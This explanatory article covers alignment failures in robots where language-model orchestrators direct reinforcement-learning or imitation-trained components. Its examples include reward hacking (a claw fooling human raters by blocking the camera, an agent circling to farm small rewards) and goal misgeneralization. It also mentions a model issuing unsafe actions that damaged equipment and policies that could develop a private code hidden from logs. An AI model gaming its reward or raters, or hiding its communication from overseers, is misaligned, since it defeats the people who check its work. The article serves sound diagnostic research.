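# Alignment risks in systems where language models direct components trained by reinforcement learning

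## The parts of a hybrid system and the ways its goal can go wrong

Many robots, game-playing programs and software agents divide their work between a large language model and other learned programs. The language model interprets a person's request, makes a plan and assigns parts of it to other components, such as a controller that makes a robot walk or a program that searches for good moves in a game. Engineers train many of these components by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers and users intend. In these hybrid systems, the goal is expressed as a sentence, a plan, a command to a component and a score used in training, and any of these can differ from what the designers and users intended.

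### The parts, in one household robot

Suppose someone tells a humanoid robot in a kitchen to clear the table but leave the tea. The language model that interprets this request is the orchestrator. It makes a plan from the request and the camera images, and chooses which component does what. It gives each component a subgoal, which may be an instruction in words, a target state or a function call. For example, the walking controller receives a forward speed and a turning rate, and the arm receives a sentence such as "pick up the blue plate". The harness is the ordinary software around the models. It passes the subgoals along, records what has happened and enforces checks. A gate is a check that a task or action must pass before the harness carries it out.

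The walking controller is a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The reward function is the numerical score that reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize. For walking, it might add points for keeping to the commanded speed and subtract points for a fall. Training often also produces a value function, a learned estimate of the future reward or the chance of success from a given state. For example, a plate held by its rim would get a lower value than a plate held firmly. Some systems use these estimates to choose between actions.

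The arm runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes how the first VLA, Google's RT-2, worked in 2023. The model produced a short list of numbers for the gripper's next position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle repeated.

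A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen after an action, and a planner can use it to try out actions before taking them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates this with an agent called PlaNet, which has a model that estimates the current state from past observations, a transition model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and a reward model that predicts the reward in each state. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards and refines its plan accordingly. A planner of this kind could find out, without breaking a plate, that one pushed towards the edge of the table will land on the floor. But the reward model defines the planner's goal. If that model gives spilled tea the same score as tea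 left alone, accurate predictions will not stop the planner from choosing a plan that spills the tea.

### Learning from a score and learning from examples

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts without being shown the correct action, a reward function scores the result, and training makes better-scoring behaviour more likely. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #7* notes that the method succeeded in simulation and in games such as Go but struggled on real robots, where trial and error is slow, expensive and sometimes unsafe, and where the reward for a task such as folding a shirt is hard to specify. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, and the policy learns to copy what they did in each situation. Lee reports that workers collected the data for RT-2 by steering 13 robots remotely through more than 130,000 task performances over 17 months.

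The training method affects what an engineer should suspect when something goes wrong. A policy trained purely by imitation has had no reward to exploit. Its typical weakness is compounding error, where a small slip puts the arm in a position that no demonstrator showed, which makes the next action likely to be worse. It can still learn the wrong goal. If every demonstrator happened to put mugs on the left-hand shelf, the policy may have learned to put them on the left, when the designer wanted them on the mug shelf wherever it was. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, pushes behaviour towards whatever raises the score, including things the designer never thought of.

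Components now in use are trained by reinforcement learning, imitation, or both. Controllers for walking and whole-body balance usually come from reinforcement learning in simulation, where falls do no damage. Language models can also run that training. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), models had four hours and control of the reward function to train movement policies for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Game engines such as AlphaZero learn by reinforcement from games against themselves. VLAs mostly start from imitation, and some then go through a final stage of reinforcement learning. The VLA that appears most often in recent tests of hybrid robots, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, learned its movements mainly from demonstrations. Results with π0.5 are therefore evidence about delegation to an imitation-trained component, and should be applied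 to reward-trained ones only with care.

### Why designers still delegate

Language models first delegated to other components out of necessity. In April 2022, Google's SayCan system put a language model in charge of a robot. The model could break cleaning up a spill into steps such as getting a rag, but other software had to produce the movements (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

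General models can now control a robot's movements too. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let language models set every motion target of a simulated two-armed robot, with no learned policy in between, on the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 trials. The best of 40 public robot policies had reached 19.34%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 reached 0.88% through the same interface. Astra's lead came from tasks that depend on understanding an instruction or adapting to a new scene. On precision tasks it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 16.75% for the best-ranked policy.

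Better use of the same model has since raised these figures considerably. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports an Astra agent that classified objects correctly in 98% of trials, compared with 56% under direct control, but still picked the right item off a moving conveyor only 34% of the time. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra reached 81.9% on RoboDojo when it first studied demonstrations of the tasks and was allowed up to ten times the usual number of steps.

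The main drawback of direct control is that it is slow. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured 7.82 minutes per episode on the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, about nine times as long as a family of VLAs needed, and 28.43 minutes on RoboDojo, more than ten times as long. The settings differed, so the ratios are rough. On LIBERO-Long++, a benchmark that Astra nearly solves, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports about a million tokens and nearly an hour per episode, which costs about a dollar by the paper's own rule of thumb. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, a test by the data vendor Toloka, Toropov (2026) reports a cost of about $5 an episode on a real two-armed robot. Astra put the named object in the right container in 90% of 20 scenes, compared with 30% for a conventional control program that Astra had written.

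A robot can leave a plate for an hour, but it must respond immediately when it loses its balance. Berman and colleagues estimate that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second, while the models they tested, all older than GPT-6 Astra, produced one every few seconds. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), Astra wrote detailed body motions for a simulated humanoid on an obstacle course. Each call took 39.86 seconds on average, compared with about 0.08 seconds for a learned planner. The 250 calls behind the last 30 seconds of movement add up to more than two and a half hours, during which the simulator held the robot still. Astra did not reach the goal in any of five attempts, while the learned planner reached it in 13 seconds.

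The same evaluation directly compared Astra with policies trained by reinforcement learning solely to turn a cylinder within a robot hand. The policies kept the cylinder within tolerance of its moving target for 76.9% of steps, while Astra did so for 0.51%. Astra usually kept its grip but barely turned the cylinder, since turning it requires letting go with some fingers while others hold on. The policies received different observations from Astra and acted more often, so the test compares complete controllers.

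Combining the two kinds of model often does better than either alone, though not always. The Galbot Team's manipulation tests, all in simulation and with π0.5 as the component, gave these success rates:

| Benchmark | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, ten two-armed tasks | 15.67% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboCasa, fifteen mobile household tasks | 22.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
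| RoboLab, ten tasks, mostly pick-and-place | 36% | 98% | 92% |

The 15.67% comes from published scores, reweighted to match the ten tasks. On RoboDojo, the component had trained on the benchmark's tasks and supplied 85.6% of the movement steps, with Astra correcting the rest. Delegation also cut token use from 1,132 million to 625 million over 50 attempts. On RoboLab, the component had never trained for the tasks, and Astra performed slightly better without it. Delegating without checking the work can be worse than not delegating. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found 5.83% success on RoboDojo when Astra only named the subgoals and π0.5 executed them without review, compared with 15.56% for Astra alone.

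Roboticists disagree about how long the division of labour will last. *Robot-Use Agents* argues that slow responses and a weak grasp of space and physics, the old objections to giving language models full control, are starting to matter less. Zeyu Shen, a Princeton doctoral student whom Williams interviewed, doubts that Astra will take full control of robots, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board, so a robot would probably need a small local model in case the connection fails. In November 2026, *VICTR* still found that Astra was a capable planner limited mainly by physical execution.

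The case for delegating is already weak when a fixed arm moves rigid objects without time pressure. On real robots, Astra completed 17 of 18 such trials without a learned arm policy. But it failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, and specialized components are still useful where contact is delicate or the surroundings change while the model computes. Direct control removes one possible source of a wrong goal, the component that might have learned it, but does not make the robot safe. Zhang and colleagues halted their tests on real hardware after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe actions, some of which damaged equipment.

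### Four kinds of failure

A robot can do harm without having a wrong goal. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulated trials, Astra was building a tower of blocks and knocked it over while reaching for the next block. Astra had the right goal but was incompetent at carrying it out. When a policy that performed well in training becomes incompetent in new situations, researchers call the failure capability misgeneralization.

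Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match what the designer wants. In their example, a policy rewarded for making money on the stock market might earn the most through illegal manipulation, because the reward counts only profit. A kitchen reward that counts objects removed from the table has the same defect, since it leaves out both the tea and the condition of the plates. The defect exists once someone writes the reward, before any policy has trained on it.

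Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function or in whatever scores the policy's behavior. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched a simulated claw through a camera and rewarded it for grasping a ball. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, and people rewarded it because this looked like a grasp. They were trying to reward the right behavior but could not see whether it had happened. Reward hacking and reward misspecification overlap, since Ngo and colleagues define hacking as the exploitation of misspecification, but an engineer has reason to distinguish them because they can need different fixes. A second camera might have solved the problem with the claw, but it would not help if the reward function left out something the designer wanted.

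Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is correct. The policy stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in mazes that held keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key, and only opened chests earned reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the ratio was reversed, the agent still gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless and fetching them delayed the reward. Collecting keys was a proxy goal, one that matches the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. The change in the ratio was a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. In the paper's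 best-known example, which follows the same pattern, an agent in the video game CoinRun runs past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for telling such behaviour from a malfunction. Write R for the intended reward and τ for a recorded stretch of behaviour. One probability, p_agt(τ), is how likely τ would be if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over many candidate reward functions weighted by their prior plausibility:

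p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

The other, p_dev(τ), is the same kind of average over fixed policies with no goal, called devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and, on average, p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ). In other words, the policy does not achieve the intended goal, but having some goal explains its behaviour better than having none.

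Langosco and colleagues argue that capably pursuing the wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence. An incompetent agent causes accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a planner that uses a world model. Improving the transition model would normally reduce errors, but if the reward model is biased, better predictions let the planner pursue the wrong goal more effectively. So far, demonstrations of wrong-goal pursuit come from small video games, while in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory, a model that seemed to understand its tasks damaged hardware through unsafe movements. Incompetence may well be the more common danger in today's robots. It is also easier to notice, because a robot that drops plates fails a test of how well it moves, while one that carries them smoothly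 to the wrong place may pass.

Suppose the kitchen robot clears the table without breaking anything but pours the tea down the sink. The orchestrator may have left out the words about the tea when it wrote the subgoal. The reward function may have been based on the number of empty cups. Or the reward function may have been sound, but the policy may have been trained only in kitchens where every cup on the table was ready for washing. Even a single component can have more than one wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the policy and the value function of one agent had learned different proxies. These faults need different fixes, so retraining the policy will not restore an instruction that the orchestrator left out. Anyone who builds or judges such a system therefore needs to be able to identify which part has the wrong goal when the system misbehaves.

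## Mapping every point where a goal is translated

When a hybrid system does the wrong thing, an engineer can find the faulty part by tracing the goal through the system to see where it changed. This is much easier with a map that lists every point where the system turns the goal from one form into another, along with the records that would show whether its meaning stayed the same. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) begins with the example of someone asking a robot to bring the mug from the kitchen counter, but to rinse it first if it is dirty. The request contains an object, a destination, an action that must come first and a condition on that action. It also leaves obvious expectations unstated, such as that the mug should arrive unbroken.

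### Drawing the map

Start by writing down the request word for word and splitting it into separate demands, including the unspoken ones. Then go through the system stage by stage and note the form that each demand takes there, such as a line in a plan, a word in a subgoal or a term in a reward function. If a demand has no form at some stage, later parts of the system can meet it only by luck or habit. Finally, name the record that would let someone check each stage afterwards, and make sure that the harness keeps it. For the mug, the map might look like this:

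| Stage | The mug request at this stage | What can go missing | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The spoken sentence | Which mug, what counts as dirty, unspoken wishes | The exact words, with camera images from that moment |
| Plan | Fetch, inspect, rinse if dirty, deliver | The condition, the order or a whole step | The full plan and every revision |
| Subgoal | "Rinse the mug" | Reasons and limits that the plan contained | The exact message that the component received |
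| Training reward | Points for water running over the mug | Anything nobody scored, such as whether the mug ends up clean | The reward code, its version and the score for each term |
| Learned goal | Perhaps "make the mug wet" | The difference between a clean mug and a wet one | No log contains it; only tests where the two goals call for different actions |
| Action | Movements at the tap | Precision, timing, a safe path | The commands that the motors carried out, with images before and after |
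| Report back | "Done" | The difference between finished and apparently finished | The verdict and the evidence behind it |

The training reward and the learned goal existed before anyone asked for a mug, but they belong on the map because they determine how the component responds to the words "rinse the mug". If the component learned by imitation, demonstrations replace the reward, and the map should record both the demonstrations and the instructions the demonstrators followed.

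An engineer can check the plan without running a robot. Hounwanou and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen-2.5 14B, 20 tasks in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and compared its plans with subgoals written by people. The model produced a usable plan every time, but on average the plans covered only 54.8% of the human subgoals in the right order. They were also too long, averaging 8 subgoals compared with about 3.6 in the human plans. The comparison relied on shared words, so it missed some subgoals that meant the same thing but were phrased differently. The model is small and dates from 2024, so the coverage figure is a poor guide to current orchestrators. The method is still an easy way to check whether "rinse if dirty" appears in the plan.

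The condition can also disappear before planning starts. Hounwanou and colleagues' planner reads a short written description of the scene. If that description mentions only "a mug on the counter", the planner gets no information about the coffee at the bottom. A camera that sees the mug from one side can miss the coffee too. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) introduces A²-MEAS, a robot system that treats missing evidence as a separate result. A language model queries diagnostic tools about the scene and directs an action model that learned from demonstrations. If the tools find an obstacle, the robot looks for another path. If they cannot see the area, the robot takes another look. Similarly, the log for the mug should distinguish "clean" from "could not see inside".

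A²-MEAS is also a good example of how to record actions. Its action model predicts 50 motor commands at a time, but the robot carries out at most 32 of them before it takes new images and predicts again. A log of predictions would therefore contain movements that never happened. The system links each executed command to the observations before and after it, with times, and stores unused predictions separately. This history matters because an error may become visible only later, such as a poor grip on the mug that goes unnoticed until the mug slips on the way to the sink.

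### Why a new orchestrator is a distribution shift

Let u be the request, s the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and g the subgoal. The orchestrator picks g based on u and s, with probability p(g | u, s). The component then chooses an action a using its policy, π(a | s, g), which is trained on the reward r(s, a, g). The request u appears in neither π nor r, so the component's only information about the request is what g contains.

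Training shapes the component's behaviour on the pairs (s, g) that come up during training. How it behaves on other pairs depends on how well it generalizes. In use, the frequency of each pair at the moment when the orchestrator issues a subgoal is

d(s, g) = Σ_u d(u, s) · p(g | u, s)

where d(u, s) is how often the system is in state s while working on request u. The orchestrator affects this sum twice. It sets p directly, and it also influences d(u, s), because earlier subgoals lead to later states. A new orchestrator therefore changes the pairs that the component meets, even if the kitchen, the requests and the component stay the same. It is itself a distribution shift. A rewritten prompt can have the same effect.

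Suppose the old orchestrator always sent "pick up the mug" before "rinse the mug". During training, the component received the second instruction only with a mug already in its hand. A new orchestrator might treat picking up the mug as part of rinsing it, and send "rinse the mug" while the mug is still on the counter. The component has often encountered a mug on the counter and often followed that instruction, but never both together. It might turn on the tap and hold an empty hand under the water. Tests that vary the kitchen and the wording separately would miss this failure.

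Before switching orchestrators, engineers can look for such pairs by giving the new one old requests and camera images, without moving the robot, and comparing its subgoals with those from training. This reveals changes in p but not in d(u, s), because the robot never reaches the states that the new subgoals would produce. Observing those states requires a simulator or a supervised trial.

The harness can also change the pairs. In a small trial, Hounwanou and colleagues trained a component by reinforcement learning in a grid world where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote the subgoals, and the harness moved on to the next one when a completion check matched the wording of the current subgoal to an event, such as picking up an object. The check was written for phrases like "unlock the door", but the language model wrote phrases like "Turn left to face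 east again". In three training runs, the harness never advanced, so the component stayed on the first subgoal for whole episodes, whatever it had already done.

The hybrid succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for a component trained without a language model. These success rates are weak evidence, because the uncertainty ranges overlapped and training lasted 30,000 steps on a task that typically needs about 500,000. The absence of any advance is much clearer evidence, and counting advances in the log would have exposed the problem early.

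The same trial had another gap because the researchers, to save computing time, had turned off the part of the reward that depended on the subgoal. Only the reward for completing the task remained, so training encouraged the component to follow a subgoal only where that helped it complete the task. The map should therefore note whether g affects the reward at all. If it does not, the component may learn to ignore its instructions while still scoring well.

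### How a constraint disappears

Now suppose there is a laptop beside the sink, and the person adds, "Keep liquids away from the laptop." The orchestrator interprets this correctly and writes it into the plan. It then sends the component the subgoal "rinse the mug", the same subgoal it would have sent without this instruction. Since the state and the subgoal are the same in both cases, π(a | s, g) is the same too. The constraint therefore cannot affect the component's actions, however well the orchestrator interprets it. The component may still keep the laptop dry, but only by chance or because it always moves that way.

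The orchestrator can put the constraint into the subgoal, as in "Rinse the mug and keep water off the laptop," but this works only if the component has learned what the extra words require. If the training reward was the same whether or not water splashed on nearby objects, nothing in the reward would have taught it this. For a component trained by imitation, it depends on whether demonstrators ever received such instructions and moved differently because of them. Adding a field for constraints to the interface does not make the component follow them.

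Alternatively, the orchestrator can handle the constraint through its choice of subgoals. It could have the robot move the laptop first, or take the mug to another sink. The component then doesn't need to understand the constraint, although the person may not want a robot with wet hands to pick up the laptop.

A separate part of the system can also enforce the constraint. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends two layers of protection around a VLA: a reasoning model that identifies what is dangerous, and low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force. Both layers can still fail to protect the laptop. A collision controller can keep the arm from hitting it, but a dripping mug can pass over it without a collision. The reasoning model may identify water as a danger to the laptop, but it cannot prevent the drip if it can only choose a subgoal and wait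 for the result.

Better reasoning in the orchestrator does not close this gap by itself. *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2* describes how to train models to reason about safety constraints that developers write into their system instructions. This makes the orchestrator more likely to notice a constraint and take it into account, but the constraint still has to reach whatever controls the movement. The map should therefore name the part that enforces each constraint and the measurement it uses. For the laptop, that might be a gate that stops the arm whenever a wet object comes within 30 centimetres of the laptop.

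### What each interface can carry

How much reaches the component depends on the form of the subgoal. Designers have used several forms:

| Interface | The mug example | What it can express | What a log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a skill list | Skill 7, "rinse mug" | Only the skills and options that the designer listed | The exact choice, which is easy to count and compare |
| Free text | "Rinse the mug and keep water off the laptop" | Almost any goal, but exact positions and forces only clumsily | The exact words, but not how the component interpreted them |
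| Code calls | If the mug is dirty, call the rinse function with the laptop as an object to avoid | Conditions, order, repetition and numerical limits, as far as functions exist for them | The program, the values it passed and the branch it took |
| Target state | A clean mug standing upright at a given position | An exact end point, but not how to get there | The target and the remaining distance from it |
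| Written reward | Points for a clean mug, minus points for water near the laptop | Trade-offs and limits along the way, as far as sensors can measure them | The code and the scores, but not what the policy will learn from them |

SayCan chooses from a list of skills, while in a system called Eureka, a language model writes the reward code. A written reward takes effect through training, so it is better suited to a skill the robot will need many times than to a single request for a mug.

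An interface that can express more also makes it harder to know what the component will do. A team can test each of 50 skills in many kitchens, but free text allows endless subgoals, and the orchestrator can write sentences unlike anything in training. The text may also go through another translation before it reaches the policy. In Hounwanou and colleagues' system, a separate language encoder turns each subgoal into 384 numbers, and the policy receives only those. If "rinse the mug" and "rinse the mug, but not over the laptop" produce nearly the same numbers, the constraint may disappear even though it is in the log of what the orchestrator sent.

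Conditional requests are easier to check when the orchestrator writes them as code. If it decides that the mug is clean without recording that decision, and leaves out the rinsing step, a log of subgoals records only that the robot delivered a mug. If it writes the condition as code, the log can record that the program checked for dirt, what result it got and which branch it took. The result may still be wrong, but an engineer can see it.

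Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals*, call language a "lossy channel" because describing behaviour in words leaves out much of the visual and physical detail. Their agent had to find the right key, open a gate and collect an apple in a simulated 3D world. The researchers trained a low-level policy to follow instructions by imitating people, froze it, and then trained a high-level policy to give it a written command every eight steps. The high-level policy learned by both imitation and reinforcement. Unlike in most hybrid systems, the part trained by reinforcement wrote the subgoals, and it was not a pretrained language model.

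The two-level agent learned harder tasks that a single policy with the same data could not. These tasks took more commands and more varied ones. "Drop it" was one of the commands that appeared more often, possibly because the high-level policy used it to correct the low-level policy's mistakes. This suggests that a series of short instructions, each based on a fresh look at the scene, can make up for some of the detail that a single sentence leaves out.

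Freezing the low-level policy also kept the commands readable. The high-level policy could use only commands that the low-level policy had already learned from people, so the two could not develop a private code. Training both policies together removes this protection. A log might then contain "rinse the mug" even though the policies now use the phrase for something else.

In A²-MEAS, an instruction such as "realign toward the opening" does not specify which opening, where it is or what went wrong last time. The system therefore combines the instruction with the positions of objects, the history of recent movements and the movement that the action model was about to make. It compresses these into a code, a set of numbers that adjusts the action model's output. On 100 simulated household tasks, the full system completed 45.4% of attempts, compared with 40.6% for the action model alone.

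In a real coffee-making task, a lighter version that used the history of movements completed one filter-handling step in 94 of 100 trials after an initial failure. Simply retrying with the same action model worked in 14. This shows that knowing what has already happened helps, but the trials did not test the full combination of language and spatial evidence.

The disadvantage is that nobody can read the code itself. A²-MEAS keeps the instruction, the spatial evidence, the history and the proposed movement in separate fields, so a log of those fields shows what went into the code, but not how much weight each one received. The system also has a known distribution shift. It learned its corrections from moments when the action model's proposal differed from a demonstration, but the robot never carried out those proposals. In use, the corrections have to work after real failures, when the filter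 is already out of place.

### The map of Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are a current example of these translations. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes an orchestrator, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (ER stands for embodied reasoning), and a VLA that carries out its instructions. The orchestrator uses the VLA as a tool and sends it instructions in free text. Byrne and Xia (2025) explain in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* that the orchestrator can also call other developer-defined functions. The VLA's training data include recordings from three types of robot, along with text, images and video from the internet. As with π0.5, its results apply only indirectly to components trained by reinforcement learning.

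In one of the paper's examples, a person asks the robot to pack a suitcase for a trip to London. The orchestrator checks the itinerary and the weather forecast, then tells the VLA to pack the rain jacket. The VLA breaks this down into shorter steps, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and sometimes into simple motions, such as moving the gripper to the left. If the jacket is missing, the problem has to go back to the orchestrator, because the instruction doesn't include the forecast and so gives the VLA no indication that an umbrella might do instead.

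The VLA can also write down its intermediate steps before it acts. This gives engineers a record of what comes between the subgoal and the movement, which most systems lack. In the mug example, the record might show that the VLA had turned "rinse the mug" into "hold the mug under the tap" without a step for emptying it first. The paper reports that these written steps improved performance on longer tasks and presents them as a way to predict what the robot will do next.

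In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a VLA that controls an entire humanoid, including its legs. The new orchestrator, ER 2, talks to people, plans tasks that last several minutes and tracks their progress. Developers can give it VLAs, navigation functions and other programs as tools (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a smaller VLA that runs on the robot and takes text and images as input. A constraint about the laptop would have to reach that model as text or an image, unless another part of the system enforced it.

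ER 2 can plan the next step while the robot is still moving. This avoids long pauses, but the orchestrator may choose a subgoal for a scene that has since changed. The map should therefore record when the camera took the image behind the decision and when the component received the subgoal. If someone put a laptop beside the sink between those two times, reviewers could see from the log why the plan ignored it.

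Hansen and Xu also give figures for the report back. ER 2 placed video frames in the correct fifth of a task's progress 57.4% of the time. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A progress estimate that is off by one fifth may do little harm halfway through rinsing a mug, but near the end it could cause the orchestrator to move on while the mug is still dirty. These tests measure what the model can tell from video, and video may not show some facts, such as whether there is still soap inside the mug.

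The orchestrator can also intervene for safety reasons. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. The orchestrator can enforce this constraint by stopping the robot, so the subgoal does not have to include it. The orchestrator can see a person approaching and respond in time, but it has much less time to respond to a drip from a mug.

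*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new VLA on 10 November 2026. The division of work stayed the same. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, the ER model managed the workflow while version 2.5 controlled the arms and hands of a humanoid that sorted metal brackets into containers. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). This is good evidence of physical skill on a real production line. It is weaker evidence of how the system would handle requests like the one for the mug, because sorting known parts into known containers leaves little room for unspoken wishes or conditions.

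The new VLA is much better at some of the movements the mug request needs. For example, its success rate at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table rose from 29% to 75%, according to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It also has a new safety mechanism that adjusts the robot's movements around physical hazards, which raised the rate of safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. On the map, the mechanism puts some constraints into the component itself, so they apply even when the orchestrator leaves them out of the subgoal. The reported gains concern obstacles and people, so a team that needs to keep water away from a laptop would have to test that separately.

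Version 2.5 also adds a language model to the training side of the map. 凤凰网 reports that another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, creates simulated versions of real scenes for the robot to practise in. It also analyses videos of failed attempts, suggests causes and tests possible fixes in simulation and on real robots. Each of these steps translates the goal again. If Argon attributes a dropped mug to a weak grip when the real cause was a wet handle, the new training may teach the robot to squeeze harder. An engineer can catch this error only by keeping the video, Argon's explanation and the resulting change in training together.

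## Setting the reward when a language model writes or scores it

Before reinforcement learning can teach a component to rinse mugs, someone has to turn "rinse the mug" into a score. This is difficult even for experts. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were not optimal. A language model can now write the reward function as code, or a vision-language model can watch each attempt and score it. In both cases, any mistake in the model's interpretation of the task becomes part of what the component learns to pursue.

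### Rewards that a model writes as code

Eureka, the system that Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for model-written rewards. It repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what the robot can observe and do. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. A reinforcement learning program trains a separate policy on each one in simulation.
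3. A fitness function, which is a measure of success that people wrote beforehand, scores the trained policies.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, along with a summary of how its fitness and each of its terms changed during training. It then writes 16 revised versions.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task, with five rounds in each search. The summary matters because a fitness score alone does not show why a reward failed. For example, if the term for water on the mug stops changing early in training, GPT-4 can rewrite that term and leave the others alone. When the researchers removed the information about individual terms on one set of tasks, the average score fell by 28.6%. Eureka's rewards beat rewards written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot.

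The search favours whatever raises the fitness score, so Eureka still needs people to define success correctly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the fitness function may not match what people want. In one test, they replaced the automatic summary with a person's comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the resulting gait, which was a little slower but more stable. A measure of speed alone would miss the improvement in stability.

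The results also vary greatly from one search to the next. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) ran Eureka with GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model, ten times on each of five simulated tasks. On average, the rewards it found were worse than the simulator's default reward on all five tasks, although the best of the ten was sometimes better. The same was true of their own system, LEARN-Opt, in which the language model also writes the measures of success. Having the model write both saves people work, but one misreading of the task can then affect both the reward and the test meant to catch a bad reward.

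Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, examined what goes wrong in reward code written by language models. They tested agents in a larger version of the key-and-door grid world that Hounwanou and colleagues used. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal succeeded 2.3% of the time. Reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote, each in a single attempt, raised the average to 58.3%, but some worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. When they trained five agents on each of five reward functions, the choice of function accounted for about 96% of the variation in success. Researchers therefore learn little about how reliably the model writes rewards by training several agents on one reward function.

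Two errors recurred in the reward functions the language model wrote. One was reward flooding, where small, repeated rewards add up to more than the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for every step forward. If reaching the goal is worth 1, an agent can get as much from 50 steps in any direction. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. The other error was misreading the interface, such as using the wrong number for an action or asking for information that the simulator did not provide.

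Letting Haiku revise its code after short training runs raised success to 97.6%, but the revision prompt also warned about common errors. When Wang and colleagues gave a single-attempt version the same warnings and a full description of the interface, success was 79.2% without revision and 94.6% with it. They repeated this comparison with three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A complete interface description and a list of known errors are therefore a sensible place to start before using repeated training runs to revise the code.

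Automatic feedback can also make a good reward worse. Wang and colleagues' system warned the language model of possible reward hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. The simulated running and hopping tasks had no definition of success, so their success rate was always zero, while their rewards could be in the thousands. The warning therefore appeared in every round, and in response the model removed useful parts of the reward. A one-legged robot trained this way scored 525, compared with 882 for one trained for the same number of episodes on the simulator's ordinary reward.

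### Rewards that a model gives by watching

On a real robot, there may be no simulator to report whether a drawer is open or a mug is clean. A vision-language model can act as a critic instead. A camera records the policy's attempt, and the critic takes the images and the instruction and returns a verdict or a score, which serves as the reward.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models as critics on 2,831 recordings of real robots. Each model scored the outcomes from 1 (no relevant progress) to 5 (a perfect result), and its scores were compared with correct scores that people had checked. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the orchestrator in Google's 2025 robot system, came 11th, with an average error of 0.906 points. The most accurate was RoboReward 8B, a smaller model that the researchers trained for this purpose, with an average error of 0.665.

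They then used both models to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The arm's starting policy had learned from demonstrations, and reinforcement learning improved it. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
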